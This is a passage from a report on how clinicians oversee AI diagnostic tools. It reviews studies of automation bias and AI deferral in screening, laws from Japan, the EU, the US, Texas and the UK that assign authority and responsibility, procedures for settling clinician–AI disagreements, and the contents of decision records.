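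In screening, a wrong "normal" from the AI is the more worrying error. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. There were few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result is consistent with PRAIM, where radiologists found fewer cancers among examinations tagged "normal" when they could see the tag.

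However, clinicians in Aberdeen and MASAI overrode the software many times. Screening readers know that most flagged women are healthy, so they are used to rejecting flags. They also know that nearly all women the software clears are healthy, so they have little reason to doubt a clearance. Automation bias may therefore be strongest when the software clears a woman, which is when a missed error is most dangerous, although neither study tested this.

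Training in the use of AI may not be enough to keep physicians from being misled by its errors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For roughly half of the physicians, the model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

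Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. In another trial that Sánchez reports, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little.

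Sánchez suggests that the form of the output makes the difference. A radiologist can check a marked region on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case has to reason much as she would to reach a diagnosis herself. Neither trial tested this hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has helped more in image reading than in open-ended diagnosis. It also implies that a specialist's review is easier to do well when the software shows where it found something than when it only reports that it found nothing.

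### Reading the case before seeing the AI's output

A service can obtain a separate judgement by having the specialist read the case before seeing the AI's output. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in MASAI read each examination without the software's marks, then again with any marks shown. They already knew the risk score, so the first reading was only partly separate from the AI. PRAIM's safety net likewise held back its alert until the radiologist had called the examination normal.

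If the specialist reads the image before seeing the AI's output, she searches the whole image without a prompt to direct her attention, and the service can store her first decision. The service can then count how often the AI led her to correct an error and how often it led her to abandon a correct reading. If she sees the AI's output from the start, nobody can separate the two effects.

But she can still abandon a correct reading at the second step. Conti and colleagues give an invented example of a radiologist who is concerned about subtle spiculations, fine lines radiating from a lesion that can indicate cancer. The AI gives the lesion a low score, so she sets her concern aside and reports it as probably benign. A later biopsy shows invasive cancer. A service could guard against this by letting the AI raise a suspicion but not remove one. PRAIM's safety net works this way, but such a rule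 can't reduce false positives.

The effect of reading order on accuracy is less clear. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein says that a mistaken AI can cause radiologists to err on cases they would otherwise get right. Based on research in cognitive science, he thinks some workflows could probably improve radiologists' performance, but he says this needs further study. The interview mostly concerns liability rather than accuracy. Bernstein found that jurors judge a radiologist less harshly if she read the images both before and after seeing the AI's output.

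The right experiment would have the same radiologists interpret the same cases in both orders, with enough time in between to forget them. MASAI and PRAIM don't provide this comparison, because each used a single order in its AI group. Bernstein notes that such studies are slow and expensive. Reading twice also takes longer in practice, which reduces the savings that led many services to consider AI.

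### What changes when the AI defers

Deferral seems to avoid the problem, since a specialist can't copy an answer that the system withholds. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians decide the same way when the system defers as they would without AI.

The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe adequately. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. For each patient, clinicians judged whether each of the three conditions was present and whether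 to give its standard treatment, which is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

All the clinicians began with three cases without AI. For the next six cases, an AI model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see only some. For the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced 28 of the 135 predictions, and almost all of those 28 were wrong. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition.

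The main results concern only those 28 predictions. In treatment, a false negative means withholding a needed treatment, and a false positive means giving an unneeded one.

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong output shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives in treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives in treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
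| False negatives in diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False positives in diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm when clinicians could see them. Withholding the predictions removed the additional unnecessary treatments but not the additional missed ones. Clinicians missed a needed treatment 42% of the time after a deferral, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. Overall treatment accuracy was also lower after a deferral (55% compared with 62%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

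The results for diagnosis are more favourable to deferral. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had chosen as their primary outcome before collecting data, returned almost to its level without AI. Clinicians still missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones, although the increase in misses was not statistically significant. This shift could harm patients because, as they note, undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment in respiratory failure. A researcher who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have overlooked the shift and concluded that deferral has practically no effect on clinicians.

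These results cast doubt on a common way of evaluating deferral systems. The tests of CoDoC and the Dutch mammography simulation assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions after a deferral as they had in ordinary double reading. If specialists miss more disease when they know the AI has abstained, such simulations overstate how many cancers the combined system would find.

Under the cost-based rule, this effect could change which women should be referred to the specialist. In the earlier example, a specialist who missed 15% of cancers was worth consulting for women with a cancer risk between about 0.008 and 0.077. If deferral increased her misses in the same proportion as in this experiment, she would miss about 20%, and the upper limit would fall to 0.059. Women with risks between 0.059 and 0.077 would then do better with an immediate recall. Nobody has measured this effect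 in mammography, so the calculation shows only that a service should not assume the specialist's ordinary error rate applies to deferred cases.

It is uncertain why the clinicians treated less. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean that. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn their attention. For example, if the AI rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult after a deferral (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17).

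Experience with similar tools may help. After a deferral, false negatives in treatment were 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and two points higher among those who had. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Medical training alone made little difference, as the increase was 11 points for physicians and ten for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training.

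The experiment was an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. The deferral mechanism was artificial, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Users of a real system would see some confident errors as well as deferrals. Clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones. The randomised comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem. It shows that deferral avoided unnecessary treatments but gives no sign that it prevented missed ones, because the two groups' false negative rates were nearly identical.

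It is also unclear whether the results apply when the AI withholds everything. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate predictions there. A screening system that defers a whole mammogram is more like that experiment. However, the specialist still knows the software was uncertain and may draw conclusions from this. In the Dutch simulation she would have had little reason to do so, because cancer was about as common in uncertain examinations as in certain ones.

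Specialists who see mostly deferred cases for years might also lose some skill, for instance because they rarely see an ordinary healthy image, but this is untested. Sánchez's search found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI, and it concerned doctors who had used AI during routine colonoscopies, not those who received deferred cases.

### The BMJ argument against the clinician in the loop

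In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. They argue from this example that patients can't rely on clinicians as a failsafe.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization generally recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although the FDA has authorised exceptions such as the retinal screening software IDx-DR.

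The next premise, drawn from the thyroid example, is that overriding the AI is more demanding than accepting its output. An endocrinologist who overrides it must document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may be liable. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but the doctor has less to explain.

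This premise holds better for some disagreements than for others. If the AI had called the nodule benign and the endocrinologist had been suspicious, she could easily have ordered a biopsy. The burden therefore mainly discourages clinicians from dismissing the AI's positive results. It also depends on local rules. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, for example, let radiologists overrule an AI finding without giving reasons in the report. The many overrides in Aberdeen suggest that the burden can be small when a service expects disagreement and has a procedure for it.

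Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* likewise objects that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and can hardly stay vigilant about every AI output. This objection is weaker for a system that defers only some cases, because it reduces the number of reviews. But if the service cuts specialists' hours in response, each specialist may be as rushed as before and have harder cases on average.

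A further premise is that clinicians have to oversee AI systems whose workings they can't inspect. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, most clinicians said they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently, so they had to trust its developers or the bodies that approved it.

How serious this is depends on what the clinician has to check. A radiologist can judge whether a mammogram shows a tumour without knowing how the software works, but she can't tell from individual cases whether the software has become less accurate across thousands of patients. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about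 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who received the alerts one patient at a time couldn't have calculated these figures.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude from these premises that the model rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. They add that it shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, a claim about liability that needs to be discussed separately. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), similarly describes the clinician's oversight as more symbolic than substantive.

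The experiments on automation bias support the conclusion that clinicians are not a reliable failsafe, but not that their review is useless. Very experienced radiologists still graded almost half of the mammograms correctly when shown a wrong suggestion, and the dermatologists who checked DERM's discharges found cancers in patients the software would have sent home. Review can prevent a good deal of harm even if it often fails, provided that nobody treats it as the only safeguard.

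### Alternatives to approving every output

Some responses to this criticism keep the clinician's review and try to improve it. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, argues that an effective human in the loop is the best way to protect patients, because the physician still has to gather the information, summarise it and recognise the AI's limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends interfaces that show uncertainty and data quality, make it easy to override the AI when appropriate, and record disagreements for quality review.

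Such improvements need testing, because plausible ones can work less well than expected. Withholding wrong predictions is one of the most direct remedies for automation bias, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment it solved only half the problem. Explaining the AI's output is another common proposal. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the prediction don't reproduce the model's computation, and may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

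Another option is to let the software settle cases and have clinicians audit a sample. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* cites software by Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays on its own and removes them from radiologists' worklists, while a human regularly checks some of its outputs. Oxipit is a client of Hardian Health, a consultancy, so Hardian's praise for the product is not independent evidence.

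An audit can detect problems that an individual clinician can't see, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, but it needs to be large when errors are rare. If the software wrongly clears one patient in 1,000, an audit of 300 cleared cases has only a 26% chance of finding an error. A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 must check about 3,000 cleared cases and find no errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found roughly one cancer in every 5,000 to 8,000 examinations tagged "normal", so an audit of 3,000 would usually find none. Auditors should also read the images without knowing that the software has cleared them, or automation bias could make them miss errors. An audit mainly protects later patients, because the hospital never rechecks most of the patients the software wrongly clears.

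Hospitals can also monitor how often clinicians override the AI, but Sánchez cautions against using that rate as a performance measure. A rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything or that the software is very accurate, while a high rate may mean that they review carefully or are tired of false alerts. He proposes pairing the override rate with regular tests of how clinicians perform without AI, and treats both ideas as research questions, not established standards.

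Legal scholars have proposed moving part of the task away from the clinician. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight depends too much on individual clinicians. His article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) distinguishes checks that a regulator or national laboratory can make centrally from those that a hospital must make locally. Hospital checks would answer the objection about sepsis alerts, since a hospital can calculate error rates that its doctors can't. The specialist would still have to decide whether the output is right for her patient.

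The most ambitious response is to prove that a system is safe enough to rely on without review. Hardian Health urges manufacturers to claim that clinicians can "rely" on their products, and names Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, as an example. It concedes that this claim requires stronger evidence. The hospital study of DERM can't provide it, because nobody knows how many of the patients dismissed by both the software and the dermatologist had cancer.

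Supporters of AI autonomy can point out that a human reviewer may lower accuracy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though it adds that these tasks don't reflect the full range of clinical practice. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a doctor's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the combinations beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. To find out whether its own specialists improve on the software, a hospital would have to compare the results of the software alone, the specialists alone, and the specialists using the software on the same patients.

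## What makes the clinician's decision binding

Even if a hospital's software were more accurate than its specialists, laws, professional rules and the hospital's own policies may still reserve the decision for a clinician. Such rules often call the clinician's decision "final", which can mean one or more of three things: authority over the patient's care; *discretion*, the freedom to depart from the AI's output; and *responsibility*, having to answer for the result to a court, a professional regulator or an employer.

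### Authority, discretion and responsibility

A clinician can have authority over a decision without being free to decide otherwise or having to answer for it. Suppose a hospital orders its radiologists to recall every woman whose AI score is above 95, and states that it alone will answer for these recalls. Nobody contacts a woman until a radiologist signs the order, so the radiologist has authority but may not refuse to sign.

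Trainee readers in English screening have discretion but no authority, because their opinions don't count towards the overall result. They normally aren't answerable for a woman's care either, since their opinions don't affect it.

Responsibility can fall on someone who has neither authority nor discretion. Suppose software clears low-scoring mammograms overnight, and the hospital lists the radiologist on duty as the responsible doctor. She never saw the images and had no chance to disagree. If one of them showed a cancer, the hospital may still expect her to explain the result to the patient and the regulator. But a court might not hold her liable, because negligence depends on her own conduct.

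A rule that gives a clinician "the final decision" may therefore determine only who signs. Whether she can protect the patient depends on whether she is allowed to refuse the AI's recommendation and whether care then follows her refusal.

### Where a duty to review comes from

Four kinds of rules can oblige a service to have a clinician review an AI result.

| Source | Example | Who must comply |
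|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | In the United States, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram | Every mammography facility in the country |
| Device instructions | Patients with ungradable retinal photographs need a specialist's examination | Practices that use the device |
| Screening protocol | Two people read each mammogram in England | Services in the national programme |
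| Hospital policy | A dermatologist checks every discharge proposed by DERM | Staff at that hospital |

The American mammography rules apply whether or not software has analysed the images, so a facility there could not adopt the Dutch hybrid design, in which the AI clears or recalls some women without a radiologist. The FDA's device class for radiology triage software covers only software that doesn't remove cases from the reading queue. A product that removed them would need a different authorisation.

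In the DERM example, the NHS permits autonomous discharge, so a specialist's review is compulsory at the hospital in north-west England only because that hospital chose to require it. Local policy can add to a statute's requirements in this way, but it cannot waive them.

### Japan's 2018 notification

In December 2018, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) explained to prefectural health departments how the law applies to AI that supports diagnosis and treatment (*人工知能（AI）を用いた診断、治療等の支援を行うプログラムの利用と医師法第17条の規定との関係について*, 2018). The ministry's position is that a physician who uses such a program is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and bears responsibility for the final judgement.

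The ministry based this on Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only physicians to practise medicine. The ministry's summary also includes an earlier official definition of medical practice as acts that someone intends to carry out repeatedly and that could harm a person unless a physician's medical judgement guides them.

The notification gives authority and responsibility to the same person. It doesn't mention discretion, although a physician who makes the final judgement must presumably be free to disagree with the software. It also doesn't require a specialist, a second opinion or any set way of checking the output. A family doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis after a glance has made the final judgement just as much as a specialist who studies the images and rejects the AI's diagnosis.

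The reasoning behind the notification was provisional. The ministry relied on a research report that called AI a mere support tool and described the physician as the decision-maker "at least for the time being". The researchers thought that physicians should answer for AI-supported care, but only if they received suitable training in AI. They considered it too early to discuss regulation.

Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, think the description of AI as a tool should be reassessed now that AI has more influence on triage and clinical decisions. In their view, a physician who suspects an abnormality that the AI does not indicate should reach a conclusion based on professional expertise rather than defer to the AI and withdraw the finding. They also doubt that a vendor can protect itself merely by stating in its terms of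 use that the physician makes the final judgement. The vendor may also have to provide a protocol for disagreements.

### European rules on oversight and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the duties for human oversight between two parties. Under Article 14, the *provider*, usually the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Under Article 26, the *deployer*, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

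These provisions protect discretion more explicitly than the Japanese notification does. However, they don't expressly require a clinician to approve each output, so they don't rule out software that decides some cases without one. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 contains no such rule for diagnoses.

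Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to clear or recall a woman probably qualifies, because it determines whether she has further tests. The exceptions are narrow for health data. A service needs either the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

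A decision signed by a clinician may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the software might face a similar argument, though it is uncertain whether courts would extend the judgment to cases where the doctor and the software are in the same hospital.

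The United Kingdom used a 2025 statute to replace its version of Article 22. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement and keep stricter conditions for health data.

### American and British rules

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software counts as a medical device. By statute, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the developer doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't use this exemption, so mammography AI is a device even if a specialist checks every result. Even for software that can be exempt, the guidance requires only that the review be possible and doesn't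 oblige a clinician to carry it out.

Texas does impose such a duty. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health care practitioners may use AI for diagnosis only if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records created with AI. The review must be consistent with standards developed by the Texas Medical Board. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI. The statute doesn't expressly require a doctor who reviews an AI report on a chest X-ray to look at the X-ray itself, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be a specialist.

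The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. Its general standards also require doctors to work within their competence and to consult colleagues or refer patients where appropriate. A family doctor who can't interpret a picture of a skin lesion must therefore consult a colleague or refer the patient, however high the software's confidence score is.

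| Rule | Authority | Discretion | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese notification | The physician | Implied | The physician |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not assigned to a clinician | Overseers must be able to override | Duties for manufacturers and hospitals, but no rule on who compensates a patient |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | Needed for meaningful involvement | Duties for the organisation that controls the data |
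| FDA guidance | Not covered | A chance to review the reasons, for exempt software | Not covered |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Not stated | Not stated | The practitioner must review the records |
| General Medical Council | The doctor, within her competence | Implied | The doctor |

None of these rules requires a specialist to review borderline outputs in particular. Those that require review or human involvement require it for every AI-generated record or every significant decision, whatever the score. A device's instructions or a protocol written by a hospital or screening programme can still create a duty that applies only to uncertain results.

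In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, Berz (2026) suggests something close to such a duty. When a clinician and the AI disagree in a high-stakes field such as cancer care, the hospital could automatically escalate the case to human review, particularly if the AI indicates low confidence or high risk. Because it depends on a disagreement, the proposal would not catch a borderline case in which a tired clinician had accepted the AI's answer. If the hospital escalated only disagreements in which the AI had low confidence, it would also miss the AI's confident errors.

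### When the AI Act's oversight duties begin

The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that Annex III lists as high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, which include the medical device regulations.

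The date for AI medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028, which the law firm CMS also gives. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The postponement covers both the manufacturer's duty under Article 14 and the hospital's under Article 26.

A device counts as high-risk under the Annex I rule only if an outside body must assess it before sale, as EU law requires for most diagnostic software. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. The earlier date presumably applies to those systems, even if they are also medical devices.

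If a product was on the market before the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only once its design has changed significantly. A clinic could therefore use such a product unchanged indefinitely without taking on the Act's oversight duties. For systems intended for use by public authorities, manufacturers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so a public hospital's duties may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

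The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. According to Mondaq, a group of member states led by Germany wanted AI in regulated products to be governed only by the laws for those products. The negotiators agreed to this for machinery but not for medical devices. However, the European Union empowered the Commission to limit individual AI Act requirements where a product law already provides equivalent protection.

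In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of the medical device regulations, which is before the European Parliament and the Council, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members certify devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

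### Ways to settle a disagreement

Even when clinicians are free to override the AI, the hospital needs a procedure for deciding what happens next. The results from Aberdeen show how much the choice of procedure matters. The software there indicated recall for 1,345 women whom the readers would have returned to routine screening.

| Who settles the 1,345 disagreements | Women recalled | Cancers found |
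|---|---|---|
| The original readers | 0 | 0 |
| Further human review, as happened | 55 | 11 |
| The AI | 1,345 | At least 11 |

Berz first considers letting the AI's decision prevail over the clinician's, which is fast and consistent but can neglect the patient's circumstances. In the Aberdeen evaluation, this would have meant recalling about one in eight of all the women, in addition to those the readers wanted to recall. It would also have removed the clinicians' discretion.

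**The first clinician decides.** This takes no extra staff time and causes no delay, so it suits emergencies, but nobody corrects her mistakes. In Aberdeen, this procedure would have delayed the diagnosis of 11 cancers.

When doctors disagree with AI, they seem to favour either relying on their own judgement or asking a senior colleague. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees. In 18 of them, majorities of 64% to 86% agreed that a physician in this position would do one or the other. But the surveys used convenience samples, and they measured what doctors expected rather than what they did. In the experiments on automation bias, many doctors followed wrong AI suggestions. The surveys also don't show which of the two options doctors prefer, which matters to a hospital that has to pay for the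 colleague's time.

A second specialist reviews the case. Berz notes that the second review adds expertise and attention to context but takes resources and may introduce subjectivity. The reviewers in Aberdeen found one cancer for every 122 disagreements.

The hospital also has to decide how much authority the second opinion has. If the second specialist has the last word, she makes the final decision and the first clinician has only made a recommendation. The hospital could instead give the two clinicians and the AI one vote each, in which case the AI's vote decides the case whenever the clinicians disagree. A hospital could adopt this rule as a neutral tie-breaker without noticing that it lets the AI decide the cases its specialists found difficult.

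When a panel arbitrates, several opinions can cancel out individual mistakes. If three specialists are each right about 80% of the time on disputed cases and make unrelated errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the cases are so misleading that each specialist is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. The gain also shrinks if the specialists make the same errors or defer to the most senior person.

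Panels also take up several specialists' time on each case, and the patient has to wait until they can meet. In the German PRAIM study, the consensus conference discussed about 400 examinations tagged "normal" for each cancer it found among them. A panel can make it unclear who was responsible for the decision, unless the hospital names one member to make it or treats all members as jointly responsible.

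**The patient hears both views.** This respects the patient's right to choose, and English law requires doctors to explain material risks and uncertainty about a diagnosis. In Japan, Ueda and colleagues find no established duty to tell patients about the AI's role. Explaining both views makes the consultation longer and may cause anxiety over a false alarm. Berz objects that patients can't reasonably choose between two authorities if they aren't equipped to assess either.

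The objection is strong if the question is whether a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour, but much weaker if the question is whether a small chance of cancer justifies a biopsy, since that depends partly on how the patient feels about the procedure and the risk. The clinician should therefore say how likely she thinks cancer is, explain why the software's result differs, and recommend a course of action. Handing over two conflicting reports without this guidance would leave the patient to make the diagnosis.

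Berz suggests combining the AI's analysis with a second medical opinion as a pragmatic compromise. She also sees no reason in principle why hospitals couldn't extend existing procedures for disputes between professionals, such as peer review and ethics consultation, to disputes with an algorithm. Peer review fits a dispute over what an image shows, while an ethics consultation is more useful when the facts are clear but people disagree about what is best for the patient.

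For a screening service, letting a second specialist make the final decision seems the best default. This costs less than a panel and still allows the first clinician's mistakes to be corrected. A panel makes more sense for the few cases in which a missed diagnosis and a false one would both do serious harm and there is time to wait.

### A second signature only for overrides

Suppose that under a hospital's stated policy, clinicians make all final decisions, but a clinician can accept the AI's output on her own and needs a colleague's signature to override it. Each clinician then has the authority only to agree with the AI, and its output stands unless two people reject it.

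The hospital could defend the policy on the grounds that clinicians sometimes override correct outputs. This defense works in the following invented example. The AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The clinician corrects 30 of these errors and accepts the other 20, but she also wrongly overrides 18 correct outputs. The colleague blocks 12 of the 18 wrong overrides and 6 of the 30 justified ones.

| Errors that reach the patient | No second signature | Second signature, same number of overrides | Second signature, one-third fewer overrides |
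|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs that stand | 20 | 26 | 34 |
| Wrong overrides that stand | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 32 | 38 |

If the clinician attempts as many overrides as before, the policy prevents six errors. If having to find a colleague discourages her from attempting one-third of her overrides, the total number of errors is the same as without the policy, but nearly all of them are the AI's. That would be worse than having no policy if the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and a wrong override usually meant a needless test.

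The policy may also conflict with Article 26 of the AI Act once that article applies to medical devices. It requires a hospital to give the people who oversee a high-risk system the necessary authority, and a clinician who can't override the system alone arguably lacks that authority. The hospital could reply that the two signatories oversee the system together, since the Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff.

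A better policy would base the need for a second signature on how much harm a mistake could do. The hospital could require one when a clinician wants to dismiss a suspicious finding by the AI, since a wrong dismissal may delay treatment, but let her order further tests without one. It should also have a colleague check a sample of the cases in which she agreed with the AI that nothing was wrong, because otherwise nobody would look for errors that she and the software had both made.

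### A specialist who never examined the patient

In another difficult case, a family doctor photographs a mole, and the AI defers the case to a dermatologist. The dermatologist sees only the photograph and reports that the mole is harmless. Under local policy, family doctors are supposed to follow the dermatologist's opinion. But the patient has told the family doctor that the mole has grown and bled over the past month, and nobody included that in the referral.

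The dermatologist is better at interpreting the photograph, but the family doctor knows something important that the photograph doesn't show. Neither has both the competence and the evidence that an independent review requires. The Japanese notification wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it makes "the physician" responsible for the final judgement and both are physicians.

Under the prescribing rules of Britain's General Medical Council, a doctor who prescribes on a colleague's recommendation must be satisfied that the medicine is needed and appropriate for the patient. By analogy, the family doctor should normally accept the dermatologist's reading of the photograph, since he has no good basis for disputing it. But he should not accept the conclusion that the patient needs no further care, because the dermatologist did not know about the growth and bleeding.

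The policy should therefore make the dermatologist's opinion binding only with respect to the information she received. If the family doctor knows something that could change it, he should be able to reopen the case, and the dermatologist should then reconsider her decision or see the patient. If he can't reach her promptly, he should urgently refer the patient to a clinic, because a needless referral does less harm than a missed melanoma.

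## What is recorded when a clinician decides

If the patient with the bleeding mole later has a melanoma diagnosed, someone will have to find out what information the dermatologist received in the referral. They can only do this if there is a *decision record*, the stored account of what the AI produced, what the clinician saw and decided, when, and why.

### The contents of a decision record

The table below shows a complete record for an invented screening examination. The software estimates the risk of cancer with an ensemble of five models. It clears women with a risk below 0.008, recalls those above 0.077 and defers the rest to a radiologist. For deferred cases, it advises recall if the risk is at least 0.02. The radiologist reads the images first without the AI's output and then with it.

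| Item | Entry | Likely location | In the signed report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Examination 48213 of 3 March 2025, four images | Image archive | Number and date only |
| Model version | 4.2.1 | Vendor log, image archive | No |
| Thresholds | Clear below 0.008, advise recall from 0.02, recall above 0.077 | Vendor log | No |
| Score and uncertainty | Risk of 0.031; the five models ranged from 0.012 to 0.058 | Vendor log, image archive | No |
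| Reason for deferral | Risk between 0.008 and 0.077 | Vendor log | No |
| First display | 10:14, the new images and those from 2022, without the AI's output | Workstation log | No |
| First judgement | 10:16, routine screening | Reading software | No |
| Second display | 10:17, the risk and an outline around an area in the left breast | Workstation log | No |
| Final decision | 10:19, routine screening, with the radiologist's name | Patient record | Yes |
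| Reason for override | Outlined area unchanged since 2022 | Reading software | No |
| Confirmed outcome | 12 October 2026, invasive cancer in the outlined area | Pathology system | No |

The signed report records only that the radiologist saw no sign of cancer and returned the woman to routine screening. It would read the same if she had first wanted a recall but changed her mind because of a low AI score, or if a fault had kept the AI's output off her screen. In the example, she overruled a correct warning. In the other two cases, the software gave her a wrong score or the hospital's equipment failed, so a different party might be at fault.

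Running the software again on the old images may not recover the lost information. The vendor may have updated the model since, and Berz points out that some systems can give different outputs for the same input. The score also means little without the thresholds, because a score of 0.031 leads to deferral under one setting and automatic clearance under another.

Berz wants clinicians to document both their decision to accept, modify or set aside the AI's output and how they reached it. The reason in the example is useful because a reviewer can check it by comparing the outlined area with the images from 2022. A reviewer could not check a note that said only that the radiologist "disagreed with the AI".

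### Linking the patient record, the image archive and the vendor's log

This information is spread across several systems. The patient record contains the signed report and usually the results of later biopsies. The image archive contains the images and often the AI's results. Thresholds and reasons for deferral may exist only in the vendor's log, possibly on the vendor's servers, so a hospital that changes vendors can lose them unless its contract guarantees access.

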